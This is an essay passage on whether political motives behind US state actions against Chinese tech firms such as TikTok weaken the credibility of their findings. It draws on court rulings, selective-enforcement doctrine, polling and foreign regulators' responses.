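Regulators accused of bias usually reply that an official's motives do not change whether a company broke the law. A strong example is the Texas case against TikTok, in which a state judge ruled on 10 September 2026 that the company had broken state consumer law, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Violated Texas Consumer Protection Law, Judge Rules* (2026). Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content* reports that the judge found TikTok had misled consumers about its content moderation and about how well Restricted Mode worked. Attorney General Ken Paxton plainly had political reasons to sue, but parents whose children used Restricted Mode were misled whatever his motives, and the ruling does not depend on any claim about China.

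American courts mostly take this view too. A defendant who complains of selective enforcement generally has to prove both that the government spared others in a similar position and that it did so for an improper reason. Courts make this hard to prove because no agency can pursue every offender, and because they don't want every driver stopped for speeding to start an inquiry into why the police chose that driver.

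The defence works better for a single case than for a whole programme. Suppose 100 apps are on sale, half of them Chinese, and 40% of each group break the law. An office that inspects 40 Chinese apps and 10 others will find about 16 Chinese offenders and 4 others. Each finding is true, but the public will think that four in five offenders are Chinese, when only half are. The office also misses 20 unlawful apps, 16 of them not Chinese, and their users get no protection.

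Some enforcement in this field does select targets for their ties to China. According to his own announcement, Paxton chose the recipients of his May 2025 privacy notices as Chinese and party-aligned companies. Florida has a unit that pursues companies with such ties. Texas used a better method in its television suits, where it began with a practice and sued five companies that used it. An office that wanted to protect its findings from suspicion of bias could easily copy that method, and would only have to add an American company to the defendants.

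Motive can also distort the remedy for a real violation, producing an order that goes further than the violation requires. Nebraska, for example, had complained about missing warnings but reached a settlement to end all sales of two camera brands. Judges can correct this kind of excess in a contested case, but nobody has to correct it in a settlement.

### Signs of lost credibility

These things should damage credibility, but there is limited evidence that they have. The clearest damage is in court. In Montana, Judge Molloy used officials' remarks about China as evidence against the state's law. In Indiana, Judge Brady described most of a complaint as posturing, though she still sent the case back to the court that Indiana wanted. In both cases the rhetoric gave the judge a reason to be more sceptical of the state's arguments. Judges' refusals to grant restraining orders against the television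 makers are weaker evidence, because the available accounts give no sign that the judges doubted Paxton's motives.

The polling evidence is indirect. The Pew Research Center found that support among Americans for a government ban on TikTok fell from 50% in March 2023 to 34% in early 2025. Most of that fall came before Trump began postponing the law, so his bargaining cannot have caused that part. Pew also asked about a ban, which a person can oppose while believing everything a regulator has said about TikTok's handling of data. No major survey seems to have measured whether people trust a finding less when the company is Chinese. A simple experiment could test this by giving all respondents the same finding and telling half that it concerns a Chinese company and the rest that it concerns an American one.

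Other governments have mostly behaved as if the American cases made little difference. Italy acted against DeepSeek before Texas did, and South Korea collected its own evidence and then let the app return. Neither country followed the United States, and neither seems to have held back for fear of looking like an American proxy.

Trade pressure has had a more visible effect on Europe's enforcement against American companies. In early September 2025, Reuters reported that the European Commission had held back a competition fine on Google because its trade commissioner was worried about American tariffs. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. Although the fine went ahead, companies under Commission investigation now have reason to think that lobbying a trade ministry may be worthwhile alongside a legal defence.
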